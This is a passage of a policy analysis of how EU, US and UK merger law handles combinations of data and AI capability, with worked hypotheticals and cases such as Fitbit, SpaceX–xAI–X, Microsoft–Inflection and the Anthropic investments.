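The hardest thing to predict is whether a firm would have a reason to use its power. In 2022, the US Justice Department tried to stop the insurer UnitedHealth from buying Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims. It argued that UnitedHealth could study competing insurers' claims data. The judge allowed the deal, partly because he thought UnitedHealth would lose customers if it misused their data. That argument is reasonable when the customers are large companies that can leave, but it would be weaker for patients or users of a free app, who rarely find out what happens to their data.

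Under the reasoning in these decisions, an authority would probably have allowed the invented group's payments firm to buy the clinics. Other clinic chains hold similar files, and the authority would expect rivals to be able to make deals with them. Whether the group could lawfully link its records would not decide the case. The purchase would raise a problem if the payments firm dominated a market where medical files would help it, such as the service for insurers in the entry-deterrence example, and no competitor could get comparable files in time.

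### AI appears only at the edges

These authorities examined advertising, sales software, music streaming, health services and vacuum cleaners one market at a time. None asked whether the buyer would end up with more capable AI across many markets. AI did come up twice in the Fitbit case, in ways that come close to the cross-sector claim.

The Commission noted that Google, with its large capacity for analysing data, might learn from Fitbit's users how to make inferences about many more people. It used this point to support its concern about advertising. The invented group could do the same with its linked records, so a dataset's owner can learn about more people than the dataset covers.

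The second was what respondents called algorithm contamination. With users' permission, Google could train a system that recommends YouTube videos on Fitbit data. The silo would keep the data itself away from advertising systems, but if one of those systems used the recommendation system's outputs, some information derived from people's heart rates and sleep would reach advertising indirectly. Several respondents wanted a rule against this.

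The Commission declined to impose a ban, which it considered burdensome and prone to error. It noted that users could refuse to let other Google services use their data. Relying on Google's figures, it also estimated that Fitbit's data could indirectly influence only a very small part of the choice of advertisements. That estimate applied to systems that combine many separate signals, such as a user's viewing history, into a score. Engineers can tell roughly how much each signal matters in such a system, but it is much harder to determine how much one dataset contributed to the abilities of a general model with billions of weights, or to remove that contribution afterwards.

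The silo does not stop Google from using Fitbit's data outside advertising if users agree. In 2024, Google researchers described a version of its general model Gemini fine-tuned to interpret sleep and exercise data from wearable devices. In October 2025, Google began testing a health coach built on Gemini in the Fitbit app in the United States. The coach combines a general model with a health dataset under one owner. This suggests that the Commission's choice of advertising as the main danger reflected how Google made its money in 2020. It is not evidence that wearable data has made Gemini better at anything else, and Google's lead in search advertising does not depend on that data.

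## The legal tests in force and whether AI capability fits them

Authorities reviewing combined datasets looked for an advantage in particular markets because merger law is about harm to competition. Under the EU Merger Regulation of 2004, the Commission must prohibit a merger that would significantly impede effective competition in the EU or a substantial part of it. The main way a merger can do this is by creating or strengthening a dominant position. Before 2004, the Commission could not prohibit a merger without finding such a position. The 2004 test also covers, for example, a merger between the second and third largest firms in a market of four, which could raise prices without making any firm dominant.

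On 7 December 2026, the Commission adopted new guidelines on how it applies this test, replacing those of 2004 and 2008 (EUbusiness, *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities*, 2026). Germany and France had pushed for changes (Euronews, *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, warned that the reform was not a "blank cheque" for creating oligopolies or monopolies (El Español, *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'*, 2026).

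The wording described here comes from the 30 April 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), and the adopted text may differ in places. EUbusiness lists protection for innovative start-ups and guidance on the benefits of mergers among the key elements of the final version, but not entrenchment, so the draft is a less certain guide to the final text on entrenchment. The legal test did not change, and Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* (2026) expected the Commission to assess most deals much as before.

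The draft requires the Commission to support its theory of harm with a consistent body of evidence, but not to quantify the harm to consumers in every case. The harm can be a higher price or a loss of quality, choice, innovation, privacy or resilience. Companies that claim benefits must present a "theory of benefit" and prove it to the same standard. The Commission also reserves the right to develop new theories of harm as markets change.

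Traditionally, the Commission looked mainly at three kinds of harm: the loss of a competitor, foreclosure, and a greater risk that the remaining firms would coordinate. A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined* identifies six more in the draft, including entrenchment, portfolio effects and access to rivals' confidential information. Entrenchment is closest to premise 3 of the cross-sector claim.

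### Entrenchment, step by step

In the draft, entrenchment comes from the assets that a merged firm gains control of. The Commission would work through four questions.

At least one of the merging firms must already be dominant. A market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough evidence of dominance, which is generally unlikely below 40%. The Commission can also consider how a firm's ecosystem protects its position.

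The acquired asset must have a plausible connection to the market where the firm is dominant, called the core market. It might be an input, a product that many of the same customers use, or something with another commercial or technical link. This seems to exclude mergers across unrelated sectors from the test, unless the acquired firm's data turned out to improve the dominant firm's product. The Commission could then argue that the data were an input.

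The assets must be important for competing in the core market, and the merged firm's control over them must make rivals less able or less willing to enter or expand. The draft's examples are data, intellectual property, infrastructure and a channel for winning customers, and it cites the Fitbit and Booking cases.

The Commission considers whether rivals have an effective and timely response, such as buying similar data elsewhere or teaming up with another supplier. Network effects, economies of scale and customers' reluctance to switch make a successful response less likely.

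The Commission can draw on the companies' internal documents, the views of customers and competitors, and economic studies, and none automatically outranks the others. The Court of Justice held in Tetra Laval that a long chain of predictions needs better evidence.

The payments firm in the earlier example, which predicts insurers' costs, could fit this theory if it had, say, 60% of that market. The firm would be dominant, the clinics' files would be related to its product, and the challenger it outbid for shopping records would have no alternative. But the challenger stayed out only because the files made each record worth much more to the firm, so the Commission would need evidence of both the increase in value and its size.

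Lawyers who advise companies expect the new section to matter. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* says the Commission may more readily challenge mergers that entrench existing dominance. BCLP's *The draft EU merger guidelines* warns that assessing whole ecosystems could make deal outcomes less predictable and discourage some of the growth the Commission wants to support.

### Data, confidential information and portfolios

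Under the draft, data can matter even where entrenchment is not at issue, because privileged access to data can be a barrier to entry and so a source of market power. Such access can also be part of a firm's "dynamic competitive potential", meaning competitive strength that its current sales don't show. A purchase price that is high compared with the target's turnover may also be a sign of this strength. A firm with low profits may still have market power if it is keeping prices low to build scale. These points suit AI developers, whose buyers and investors may pay for expected growth and whose present profits may reveal little about their competitive position.

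A separate theory is that a merged firm might learn confidential information about a rival's prices, customers or product plans, and then compete less aggressively or discourage the rival from investing. Even if a contract or law restricts the use of such information, under the draft the Commission also considers how likely someone is to detect a breach and how large the penalty would be.

This theory applies quite naturally to AI. Businesses that rent a model send documents, code and questions about their work to its developer. If the invented group bought the developer, a competing payments firm that used the model might be sending its plans to a rival's sister company. The concern applies whether or not combining payment records with clinic files improves a model.

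A merger between makers of products that are neither substitutes nor complements can raise concerns about portfolio effects if the same customers buy both products and the merged firm gains bargaining leverage over them. Such mergers rarely raise concerns if the products have few customers in common.

Suppose a chain of shops uses the group's payments and haulage firms. Losing the payments service would cost the chain €20,000 while it found a replacement, and losing the haulier would cost it €15,000. Under separate owners, the two firms could threaten it with losses of €35,000 in total. If losing both at once would also cost €35,000, a single owner gains no leverage. If losing both would cost €50,000, because the chain could neither take payments nor deliver goods, a single owner could threaten it with another €15,000 in losses.

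This is one of the few theories that could apply to a merger between unrelated businesses, but its mechanism doesn't involve data. Under the draft, market power in several separate markets isn't enough by itself. The Commission would also look for evidence such as a large overlap in customers or a history of linking negotiations over different products.

### The Innovation Shield

The draft provides an "Innovation Shield" for some deals involving small innovative companies or research projects. If a deal meets the conditions, the Commission will in principle not find harm under any theory, including entrenchment.

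| Relationship between the companies | Conditions for the shield |
|---|---|
| No overlap and no closely related activities | None |
| One company's research project could compete with the other's existing product | Market share of no more than 40%, and at least three other independent projects with similar potential |
| Both companies have competing research projects | At least three other independent projects with similar potential |
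| The companies have overlapping research capabilities | Combined share of no more than 25% of research in the field and in the industry |
| One company's project relates closely to a market where the other is active | Share of that market of no more than 40% |

The draft is more lenient towards buyers of start-ups. In the second and fifth rows, a deal that fails the conditions can still keep its protection unless the buyer is the largest firm in the market or a "gatekeeper", a large platform that the Commission has designated under the Digital Markets Act.

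The first row has no limit on the buyer's size. A company with 80% of the market for card payments could buy a small AI start-up under the shield if the start-up's work wasn't closely related to payments. Deals between less related businesses are therefore safer, which is the reverse of what people worried about cross-sector data would want. They could argue that AI models are becoming an input to almost everything, so a model developer is closely related to most buyers. If the Commission agreed, it would apply the fifth row, and the buyer's 80% share would matter again.

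The shield would probably not cover the purchase of a leading developer of general models, because such a company is no longer small. It matters more for small firms that a large group might buy before they become important.

### The American and British tests

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions whose effect may be to substantially lessen competition or to tend to create a monopoly. Guideline 6 of the 2023 merger guidelines explains how this can apply to a merger that entrenches or extends a dominant position. The antitrust agencies first ask whether one of the firms has durable market power, using its market share or direct evidence such as its ability to raise prices. They then ask whether the merger would raise barriers to entry, remove a young company that might become a threat, or extend the firm's dominance into a related market. Raising barriers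 includes making it harder for customers to switch and depriving rivals of the scale they need.

The Federal Trade Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, kept the 2023 guidelines in force when he took over under a new administration in February 2025. He argued that guidelines would be of little use to companies and courts if they changed with every administration. The 2023 guidelines don't bind judges, however, and their section on entrenchment has had little influence in court. In 2024, judges stopped the mergers of the handbag makers Tapestry and Capri and of the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons, but both cases were about direct competitors.

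In May 2023, before it issued the guidelines, the agency brought a case similar to one about entrenchment across different products. It sued to stop the drug company Amgen from buying Horizon because it feared Amgen would offer insurers rebates on its existing drugs in return for favouring Horizon's. The companies settled that September by promising not to link the products this way. The agency was worried about the bargaining power of a large portfolio, which resembles the shop example more than the claim about data.

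Under the British test, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decides whether a merger may be expected to cause a substantial lessening of competition in a UK market. After a full investigation, the standard is whether this is more likely than not. The CMA's 2021 merger assessment guidelines cover foreclosure by conglomerates and the loss of firms that might become strong competitors, but have no separate category for entrenchment. The CMA could make much the same argument under those headings, as long as it identified a market in which competition would suffer.

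Britain deals with some non-economic concerns separately. Ministers can intervene in mergers to protect media plurality, financial stability or the response to a public health emergency. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can also block acquisitions that threaten national security, even if the CMA has no objection. Buyers must notify the government of many deals in sensitive fields, including AI.

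### The invented group's purchase under the EU test

Suppose the group's purchase of the model developer is large enough for the Commission to review. The payments firm has 25% of its market, and the developer has 8% of the market for renting general models to businesses. The firms don't compete, so the deal leaves both shares unchanged.

The entrenchment theory fails at the first step because neither firm is dominant. Having 10 million customers doesn't make a firm dominant if its competitors have 30 million. If the payments firm had 60% of the fraud detection market, the theory would pass the first step. It would also pass the second, because the developer's model is an input to fraud detection. It would probably fail at the third, because competing fraud detectors can rent similar models elsewhere or download one and fine-tune it.

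The group already owns the clinics, so it is not buying its strongest asset, the linked payment and medical records. The Commission has to compare the merger with what would happen without it. Without the merger, the group could still train another developer's model on those records, if privacy law allowed. Even if combining the records gave the group power, buying the developer would not have caused it.

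The Commission might instead argue that the group would become dominant in AI capability, but it would first have to define a market. A market consists of products that customers treat as reasonable substitutes. Customers buy coding tools, chatbots, fraud detection or access to a model for their own software, not capability as such, and a developer can lead in one of these and trail in another. Test scores are useful evidence of which products compete closely, but they don't measure market share.

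The draft makes an exception for innovation. It lets the Commission examine competition between research organisations before it knows what products will result, and measure their strength by research spending or patents. If one leading AI developer accounted for 30% of the relevant research spending and bought another with 20%, their combined 50% would be double the limit for the Innovation Shield. The Commission could then argue that losing one of the few leading laboratories would weaken innovation, without waiting for a product market to form. But the theory depends on the two firms having overlapping abilities, which a payments group and a model developer don't have.

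The deal could still harm rival payments firms that rent the developer's model. The draft discusses these "diagonal" mergers, in which one company mainly supplies the other's competitors. The Commission considers them less likely to bring the benefits of merging a supplier with its own customer. If the rivals had no good alternative, the group might raise their prices or give them a worse model. With several capable developers competing, they could probably switch. Their confidential information would remain at risk until they did, so a promise to keep their data separate is the most plausible condition for clearance.

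### Benefits that come from the same data

If the Commission found harm, the group could argue that customers would gain more than they lost. The draft recognises direct benefits, such as lower costs or better products, and dynamic ones, such as a greater ability to invest and innovate. Both kinds must be verifiable, depend on the merger, and reach substantially the same consumers the merger would harm.

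Suppose the merger would cost each of the 10 million payments customers €2 a year in higher prices, or €20 million in all. Suppose also that the group shows that adapting the developer's model to its linked records would improve diagnosis in the clinics, worth €30 a year to each of its 2 million patients, or €60 million. The benefit is three times the harm, and €45 million of it would go to the 1.5 million patients who also use the payments firm. But the other 8.5 million payments customers would pay more and get no benefit. The Commission doesn't have to ensure that every individual gains overall, but under the draft it is unlikely to accept benefits that reach only a small share of the people harmed.

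The result would differ if the same model reduced fraud by €3 for each of the 10 million payments customers. The group would then have to show that it couldn't get the benefit without the merger, for example by renting the model and fine-tuning it under contract. Showing that a merger would be more profitable isn't enough.

Here the group faces a dilemma. If it says that only an in-house developer could safely work with such sensitive records, it explains why it needs the merger, but it also suggests that rivals without their own developer could not offer an equally good service. If it says that a contract would work just as well, it weakens the case for harm but can no longer claim that the benefit depends on the deal. The group could still succeed on both points, because a benefit can be specific to a merger and still leave rivals with other ways to compete. But the dilemma means that evidence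 about how well a combined dataset works can help either side.

### Capability as future market power

People who want authorities to count AI capability as harm can argue for this within the existing test. Merger control is supposed to consider future effects, and AI capability may later lead to market power. A developer with the best model might use it to speed up its own research, widen its lead and eventually dominate many markets. By the time its share of any one market reached 50%, it might be too late to restore competition. Separating the merged companies would not remove what a model had already learned from their combined data.

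The draft gives this argument some support. It allows for competitive strength that market shares don't show, harm that occurs years later and new theories of harm. The Commission doesn't have to wait for harm to become visible or to prove the exact price increase that would follow.

However, it must predict the harm with reasonable certainty, and each step of this argument is open to dispute. Capability must give a lasting lead, the lead must become power over customers, and the merger must contribute to both. The draft normally treats a competitor's entry or growth as timely if it happens within two years. The order of the leading AI developers has changed within about that time, which suggests that rivals can often catch up soon enough to meet this standard. They may not continue to do so, especially if AI research starts to depend mainly on AI.

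The draft also gives later effects less weight, so it would discount both a harm expected in eight years and a medical breakthrough that the companies promised in eight years. This equal treatment is fair in principle, but it is poorly suited to distant, irreversible risks because waiting for better evidence may remove the chance to act.

On balance, the existing test seems able to consider capability as evidence of market power, particularly when two leading developers merge. It doesn't support treating every gain in capability as harmful, because customers want better models.

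### Capability as political or security power

Some of the power that people fear has little to do with prices. Suppose the developer in the example has only 8% of its market, but its newest model is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. The payments group buys the developer, and service and prices stay the same for every customer. If the group could then break into its competitors' systems or a government's, it would have gained a dangerous kind of power without increasing its market power.

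A similar concern arises if one group could use AI to influence elections or monitor large numbers of people. In the draft's introduction, the European Commission writes that merger control helps to maintain "a balance of power that is essential to democratic societies", and gives the example of limiting concentration in the media. But none of the draft's theories of harm is about political power.

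Some of these worries can be framed as harms to competition. If hospitals or banks became dependent on one developer, they might have no replacement when its service failed. The draft counts security of supply and resilience as aspects of competition, so the Commission could consider this risk. But an AI's ability to hack or persuade doesn't give the developer's customers a worse deal, and calling it a loss of quality would stretch the test far beyond its usual meaning.

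One argument for reading US merger law more broadly is historical. In 1962, the Supreme Court said that fears of rising economic concentration had led to the 1950 amendment to that law. The amendment's supporters had also worried about the effects of concentration on democracy. But modern US merger cases are decided on economic evidence, as the EU's are.

A competition authority is also badly placed to judge such power. Its economists can estimate how customers would respond to a price rise, but they have no comparable method for estimating a threat to democracy. A merger also may not create the dangerous capability. The developer could find software weaknesses before the payments group bought it, and still could if the Commission blocked the deal. The merger changes who controls the model, which security reviews already address.

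### Proposals to widen the test

Governments could act against mergers on grounds other than competition. EU governments can already take measures against a merger that the Commission has cleared, to protect public security, media plurality or the soundness of financial firms. To protect any other interest, they need the Commission to recognise it. A government that acts must identify a specific risk and show that its measure is suitable and goes no further than necessary. The EU could add the concentration of AI capability to the recognised interests, but its 27 governments might then judge the same deal differently, and some might use the new ground to protect a national company from a foreign buyer.

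Another possibility is to shift the burden of proof to the buyer. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, a 2021 US House bill that did not pass, would have required the largest platforms to prove that an acquisition would not strengthen their position. It also stated that gaining access to more data could be enough by itself to strengthen that position. Under such a rule, if neither side could show what the combined cross-sector data would do, the platform would lose.

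A British panel led by the economist Jason Furman suggested a different change in 2019. It wanted the CMA to weigh the size of possible harms and benefits as well as their likelihood. Suppose a deal has a 10% chance of causing €1 billion of harm and a 90% chance of bringing €50 million of benefits. The deal would pass a test of whether harm is more likely than not. It would fail the panel's test, because the expected harm is €100 million and the expected benefits are only €45 million. This approach suits fears about AI, where the worst outcomes may be improbable but very harmful. However, nobody can estimate a 10% chance with much confidence, and changing it to 4% would reverse the result. The British government did not adopt the proposal.

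Critics of the EU draft think it already goes too far in this direction. In its response to the consultation, the law firm Freshfields (2026) argued that the guidelines should contain no presumptions of harm, and objected that excluding gatekeepers and the largest firms from the Innovation Shield amounts to an implied presumption. It also asked the Commission to explain when each theory of harm would be relevant, so that companies could tell risky deals from safe ones. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, welcomed the equal treatment of harms and benefits but complained that the Commission is trying to do too much at once in the draft. The centre sees predictable merger review as one of Europe's main attractions for investors.

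The Commission softened its approach to abuse by dominant companies, a related field, after similar objections. Its 2024 draft guidelines relied much more on presumptions than the final version does. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) adds that the Commission did not return to the more economic approach of its 2008 guidance.

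The argument about certainty is strongest against vague aims such as preventing "too much AI capability", because no company could tell in advance whether its deal would meet them. It is weaker against a presumption with a clear threshold, whose outcome can be easier to predict than that of a case-by-case investigation. But a clear threshold may cover the wrong firms. A threshold based on the number of users or connected services would cover Meta and Microsoft, whose models trail the leaders, but could miss a developer with an excellent model and few other products. A threshold based on company value would also cover the leading developers, along with many large companies that have little to do with AI.

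## Data combinations that merger review does not reach

An authority can apply its tests for harm only if it has jurisdiction to review the deal. Under most merger laws, someone must gain control of a business they didn't control before, and the deal must be big enough, usually measured by the companies' turnover. Neither condition depends on how much data the companies hold.

The European Commission reviews a merger if the companies have a combined worldwide turnover of more than €5 billion and at least two of them each earn more than €250 million in the EU. A lower set of thresholds covers deals between companies with substantial sales in at least three member states. Suppose the invented group's clinics earn €100 a year from each of their 2 million patients. Their turnover is €200 million, all in one country, so the Commission would not review their sale to a payments firm, however large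 the firm. A national authority might, because its thresholds are lower.

In the United States, whether companies must notify the antitrust agencies of a deal depends partly on its value. Consilium Law gives the 2026 thresholds as $133.9 million, or $535.5 million for deals that companies must notify regardless of their size. The agencies can sue over a deal that nobody had to notify, but they have to learn about it first.

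### SpaceX, xAI and X

Elon Musk's companies have combined several kinds of data, mostly without a merger review. Musk bought the social network Twitter in October 2022 for about $44 billion, after the US waiting period for merger review had expired without a challenge. He renamed it X and founded the AI developer xAI in 2023. xAI took over X in March 2025, and Musk said this would "combine the data, models, compute, distribution and talent" of the two. In February 2026, his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the value of the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

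X brought about 350 million posts a day, according to Social Media Today, and xAI brought conversations with Grok. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, reports about 550 million monthly users of X and Grok together. SpaceX brought Starlink, its satellite internet service, which had about 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. Michael West Media's *Musk’s Starlink to allow consumer data to train AI* (2026) reports that Starlink collects customers' locations, contact details, card details and IP addresses, and "communication data" such as audio and shared files.

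SpaceX gave data little weight when it explained its merger with xAI. Its stated aim was to put data centres in space, as Berg (2026) reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*. In its prospectus, SpaceX adds that it can launch the satellites and connect them to users through Starlink. The data it singles out as an advantage comes from X, which it calls a "data engine" for its AI. xAI was already training Grok on X posts when X and xAI were separate companies, so it didn't need either merger to get that data.

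Just before the merger, in mid-January 2026, SpaceX revised Starlink's privacy policy to allow AI training on customers' personal data. Reuters' *Musk's Starlink updates privacy policy to allow consumer data to train AI* (2026) reported the change while the merger talks were under way. The next day, according to MEXC, Starlink added to its help pages that it would not use individual browsing records or the addresses of sites people visit. Digitec found no sign in the policy that Starlink stores such records.

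The press reports describe the opt-out as covering AI training in general, but Duong (2026), in *Starlink allows third-party collaborators to use personal information globally*, describes it as covering only training by "third-party collaborators". The wording of the tick box that MEXC quotes fits this narrower reading. If the narrower reading is right, customers who opted out in January to keep their data from xAI may have lost that protection in February, when xAI stopped being a third party.

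Linking Starlink's records to X would cover few of X's users. Even if every Starlink subscriber also used X or Grok, they would make up less than 2% of the 550 million monthly users, though one subscription often serves a whole household. It is not publicly known whether SpaceX has trained Grok on any Starlink data.

### Why the merger was probably exempt

American merger notification law treats an individual and all the companies that individual controls as one "person". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Intraperson transactions*, an acquisition is exempt if the buyer and the target belong to the same person. In an FTC letter, company A owns all of company C and buys 54.3% of company B at the same moment that B buys C. A has to report its purchase of B, but B doesn't have to report its purchase of C, because A controls C both before and after the purchase.

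The exemption requires control through at least half of the voting shares. In one case, FTC staff denied it to a company that controlled a subsidiary through a contractual right to appoint half the directors.

Musk clearly passes this test at SpaceX, where Consilium Law estimates that he had 42% of the shares but 79% of the votes. Consilium Law reasons that the merger needed no filing if he was also the ultimate parent of xAI. It is uncertain whether he held at least half the votes at xAI. SpaceX's prospectus suggests that he did, because it describes SpaceX's purchase of xAI and xAI's purchase of X as deals "between entities under common control". American accountants generally use that label only when the same holder has most of the votes in both companies.

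The merger was therefore probably exempt, but this is an inference. American merger filings are confidential unless the agencies agree to end the waiting period early, so the lack of a public notice doesn't prove that nobody filed. Reports of an American inquiry into the merger are unsourced and unproven. Commentators have called for one, and an article on JD Supra describes immediate antitrust and national security concerns, but neither is evidence that an inquiry exists. The European Commission also treats reorganisations among companies with the same controller as outside merger control.

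Much smaller deals by the same people did go through review. Tesla, which Musk runs without voting control, wanted to exchange its investment in xAI for a small stake in SpaceX. Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that FTC filings in March 2026 named Tesla as the buyer and Musk as the seller. A summary by Govly (2026) lists both among the parties in the FTC's *Granting of Requests for Early Termination of the Waiting Period* (2026). Stanciuc's *FTC clears Musk to acquire SpaceX alumni startup Mesh Optical Technologies* (2026) reports that in June the FTC fast-tracked the purchase of Mesh Optical, a start-up that makes data-centre components. According to PYMNTS, the agency's records name Musk himself as the buyer. These filings make it more likely that the FTC regards Musk as the person who controls SpaceX, which the exemption requires.

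SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere, the developer of Cursor, was not exempt from merger review because Musk did not control Anysphere. Law360's *SpaceX Inks $60B Cursor Deal As Gibson Dunn, Kirkland Lead* put the price at about $60 billion, and SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reported in August that SpaceX was completing the regulatory steps. Merger law therefore covered the programming data that went into Grok 4.6, but probably not the combination of a social network, a chatbot and a satellite internet service.

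A merger of SpaceX and Tesla would be the largest real test of the cross-sector claim so far. It would put footage from the cameras on customers' cars under the same owner as X posts and Starlink records. On 30 November 2026, Dina (2026) reported in *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance* that the companies could agree a deal before the end of the year and that the EU and China would have to clear it. Stanciuc (2026) had written in *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies* that EU approval was very likely to be necessary. Opinion on US review is less clear. A former Justice Department official quoted in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026) called the antitrust risks real but said regulators tend to see vertical mergers as good for competition.

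### Stakes and partnerships with AI developers

Large technology companies have invested billions in AI developers without buying them outright. Whether an authority can review such a deal depends mostly on how much influence the investor gains.

Macfarlanes explains that British law has three levels of control. The lowest is material influence over a company's policy, the next is control in practice, and the highest is legal control, usually through a majority of votes. Gaining control at any level can count as a merger, and so can moving up from one level to the next.

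The CMA asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023. It found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. But the CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal becomes public, so it could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained control in practice. In March 2025 it decided that this hadn't happened. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March and ended the next day, after 15 months of preliminary work. According to the summary of the CMA's decision, the relationship kept changing during the investigation.

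The CMA decided only that it could not examine the partnership as a merger. It stressed that this was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns, National Technology News reported in *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. A company that builds up influence gradually can therefore avoid review if nobody acts at the first step.

The CMA also declined to review two investments in Anthropic in 2024, for different reasons:

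| Investor | Reason the CMA could not review the investment |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies' combined share of supply was too small |
| Alphabet | Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic |

Alphabet's stake in Anthropic carries no votes or board seats. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic at the time, but its deal did not meet the size test for merger review, which does not depend on the amount invested.

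Partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers have more to do with computing power and access to models than with customers' data. But in January 2025, FTC staff reported that they can also give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information about AI developers that others can't get. A payments firm and a clinic chain could form a similar partnership, in which one buys a small stake in the other and they agree by contract to share data, while remaining separate companies.

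### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

In March 2024, Microsoft hired two founders and most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Microsoft bought no shares, and Inflection stayed in business.

The CMA decided that it could review the Inflection deal as a merger because the team and its know-how, together with the licence, amounted to part of a business. It cleared the deal in September 2024. Germany's authority agreed that the deal was in substance a merger, but found that Inflection didn't have enough business in Germany for the authority to have jurisdiction. The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger, but it needed requests from member states to review the deal and dropped the case when they withdrew them.

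American practice leaves more room for such deals. Companies have to notify regulators when they buy voting shares or assets, and an exclusive licence can count as an asset, but a non-exclusive one generally doesn't. Google's deals with Character.AI in 2024 and the programming start-up Windsurf in 2025 combined hiring with a non-exclusive licence, as did the chip maker Nvidia's deal with Groq, another chip designer, in December 2025. The reported prices were about $2.7 billion, $2.4 billion and $20 billion respectively. Meta took a different route with the data company Scale AI, buying 49% of it in non-voting shares.

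Such deals mainly transfer skills and technology, so they concentrate AI capability more than they combine data. Meta's deal with Scale AI is a partial exception, because Scale AI prepared training data for several of Meta's rivals. Some of them reportedly cut back their work with it after the deal because they feared Meta would learn about their plans.

### Targets with little revenue

A start-up can be worth billions of dollars with almost no sales. In 2020 Illumina, the leading maker of gene-sequencing machines, agreed to buy Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer, for about $8 billion. Grail had no sales in the EU, so the deal fell below every European threshold for merger review. The European Commission still invited member states to refer the deal to it, accepted a request from France and others, and prohibited the purchase in 2022. It also fined Illumina €432 million for completing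 the purchase during the review.

In September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals from countries that had no power to review the deal under their own law. The Court reasoned that companies need to be able to tell in advance whether they must wait for approval. The Commission then withdrew its decisions. The judgment also led the member states to withdraw their requests about Inflection two weeks later.

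Lawmakers have tried two main ways of closing this gap. Germany and Austria added thresholds based on the price of a deal, set at €400 million and €200 million respectively, which would have covered a deal like Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. The target must also have a significant presence in the country, a condition Inflection did not meet in Germany. Other countries, including Italy, Denmark and Ireland, let their authorities call in deals below the usual thresholds if they see a risk to competition. Italy used this power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli software company Run:ai to the Commission, which cleared it. Nvidia challenged the referral in court, arguing in effect that call-in powers bring back the uncertainty the Illumina judgment had removed.

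Since January 2025, Britain's CMA has been able to review a deal if one company has at least a third of the supply of some product in Britain and more than £350 million of turnover there, and the other has a link to the country. Unlike the older share test, this threshold doesn't require the companies' products to overlap, so it is probably the one best suited to cross-sector mergers. Amazon's investment in Anthropic might well meet it today, although the CMA would still have to find that Amazon had gained influence.

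None of these thresholds measures data. A price threshold is a rough substitute, because a buyer who expects a dataset to be valuable should pay more for the company that holds it, but it misses a struggling company with a large archive. If the invented group bought a bankrupt clinic chain for €5 million, it could get a million patient files in a deal too small for either price threshold.

### Growth, new terms and contracts

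Most companies collect data through businesses they built themselves. Alphabet, for example, started its payments service and Waymo taxis in-house. Launching a new product involves no acquisition, so merger authorities have nothing to review.

A company may still need permission to combine records from its services, but it can often get it by changing its terms. In March 2012, Google replaced more than 60 privacy policies with one that let it combine information across most of its products. Another policy change in 2016 let it include DoubleClick's browsing records. SpaceX needed only to revise the privacy policy for Starlink.

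Contracts can give a company data from unrelated sectors. In 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's AI company DeepMind records on about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the trust had not handled the records lawfully, but no merger authority was involved because DeepMind acquired no part of the hospital. In 2018, Bloomberg reported that Google had paid Mastercard for transaction data and used it to estimate whether online advertisements led to purchases in shops. Google said it could not see individuals' purchases.

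Google's deal with Mastercard is close to what the cross-sector claim predicts, since it combined payment records with advertising data about the same people. It also shows that a merger may add little, because Google wanted an answer to one question and could get it without owning a card network. Teece's argument that a firm can rent out spare capacity applies here.

### Governments joining their own databases

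Governments hold more kinds of data about the same people than any company does. On 20 March 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another. The order also called for federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

Agencies have since linked several databases. The immigration service connected its citizenship-checking system to Social Security records so that state officials could check many voters at once. In June 2025, the Supreme Court let staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. The tax authority agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for, but a federal judge blocked the sharing in November 2025.

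That last exchange also shows how difficult linking records can be. Immigration officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the tax authority matched about 47,000, less than 4%. Government records should be easier to link than companies' customer files because many contain a Social Security number, but the request often lacked the details needed for a reliable match.

Merger law covers businesses, so it does not apply when one agency gives records to another. Privacy statutes and the courts limit that sharing. The agencies have used the linked records to find particular people and check their eligibility, which does not require a general-purpose AI model. Neither they nor a contractor would need to make an acquisition to train AI on the combined records later.

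### How much came from mergers

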